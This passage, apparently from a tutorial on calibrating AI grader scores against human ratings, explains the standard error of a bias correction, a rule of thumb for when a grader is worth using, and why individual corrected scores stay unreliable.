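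No weighting can make a grader useful if its extreme scores are random. Suppose nearly all the answers deserve a 3 and the grader gives each a 1 or a 5 at random. The human ratings hardly vary, but the differences between them and the grader's scores have a standard deviation of 2. The simple correction then has a standard error of 0.21, far worse than that of the human ratings alone, and the best *λ* is 0, which means ignoring the grader. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a grader is worth using if *r*² is at least 0.4 and not worth using if it is below 0.2.

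### Why individual scores stay unreliable

The correction applies to the average, not to the score of any one answer. Subtracting 0.4 from every score in the example would turn the fives into 4.6 and the ones into 0.6, which isn't on the scale. The adjusted scores would still typically differ from the human ratings by a full point, because subtracting a constant doesn't change the standard deviation of the differences. The standard error of 0.115 measures only the uncertainty in the average.

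In Case B, the grader's average already equals the examiner's, so the average needs no correction, yet 60 of the 100 scores are wrong. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* reports a similar experimental result. Balancing the marked examples in the prompt removed the grader's excess acceptances but left its verdicts on individual answers unreliable.

The evaluator could also replace each score with the average human rating of the answers that received it, perhaps 4.2 for every 5 and 1.6 for every 1. The scores would then be closer to the human ratings on average, but there would still be only two different scores. If the grader gave a 5 both to the student who wrote that collisions are impossible and to the one who wrote that they are rare, both would get 4.2.
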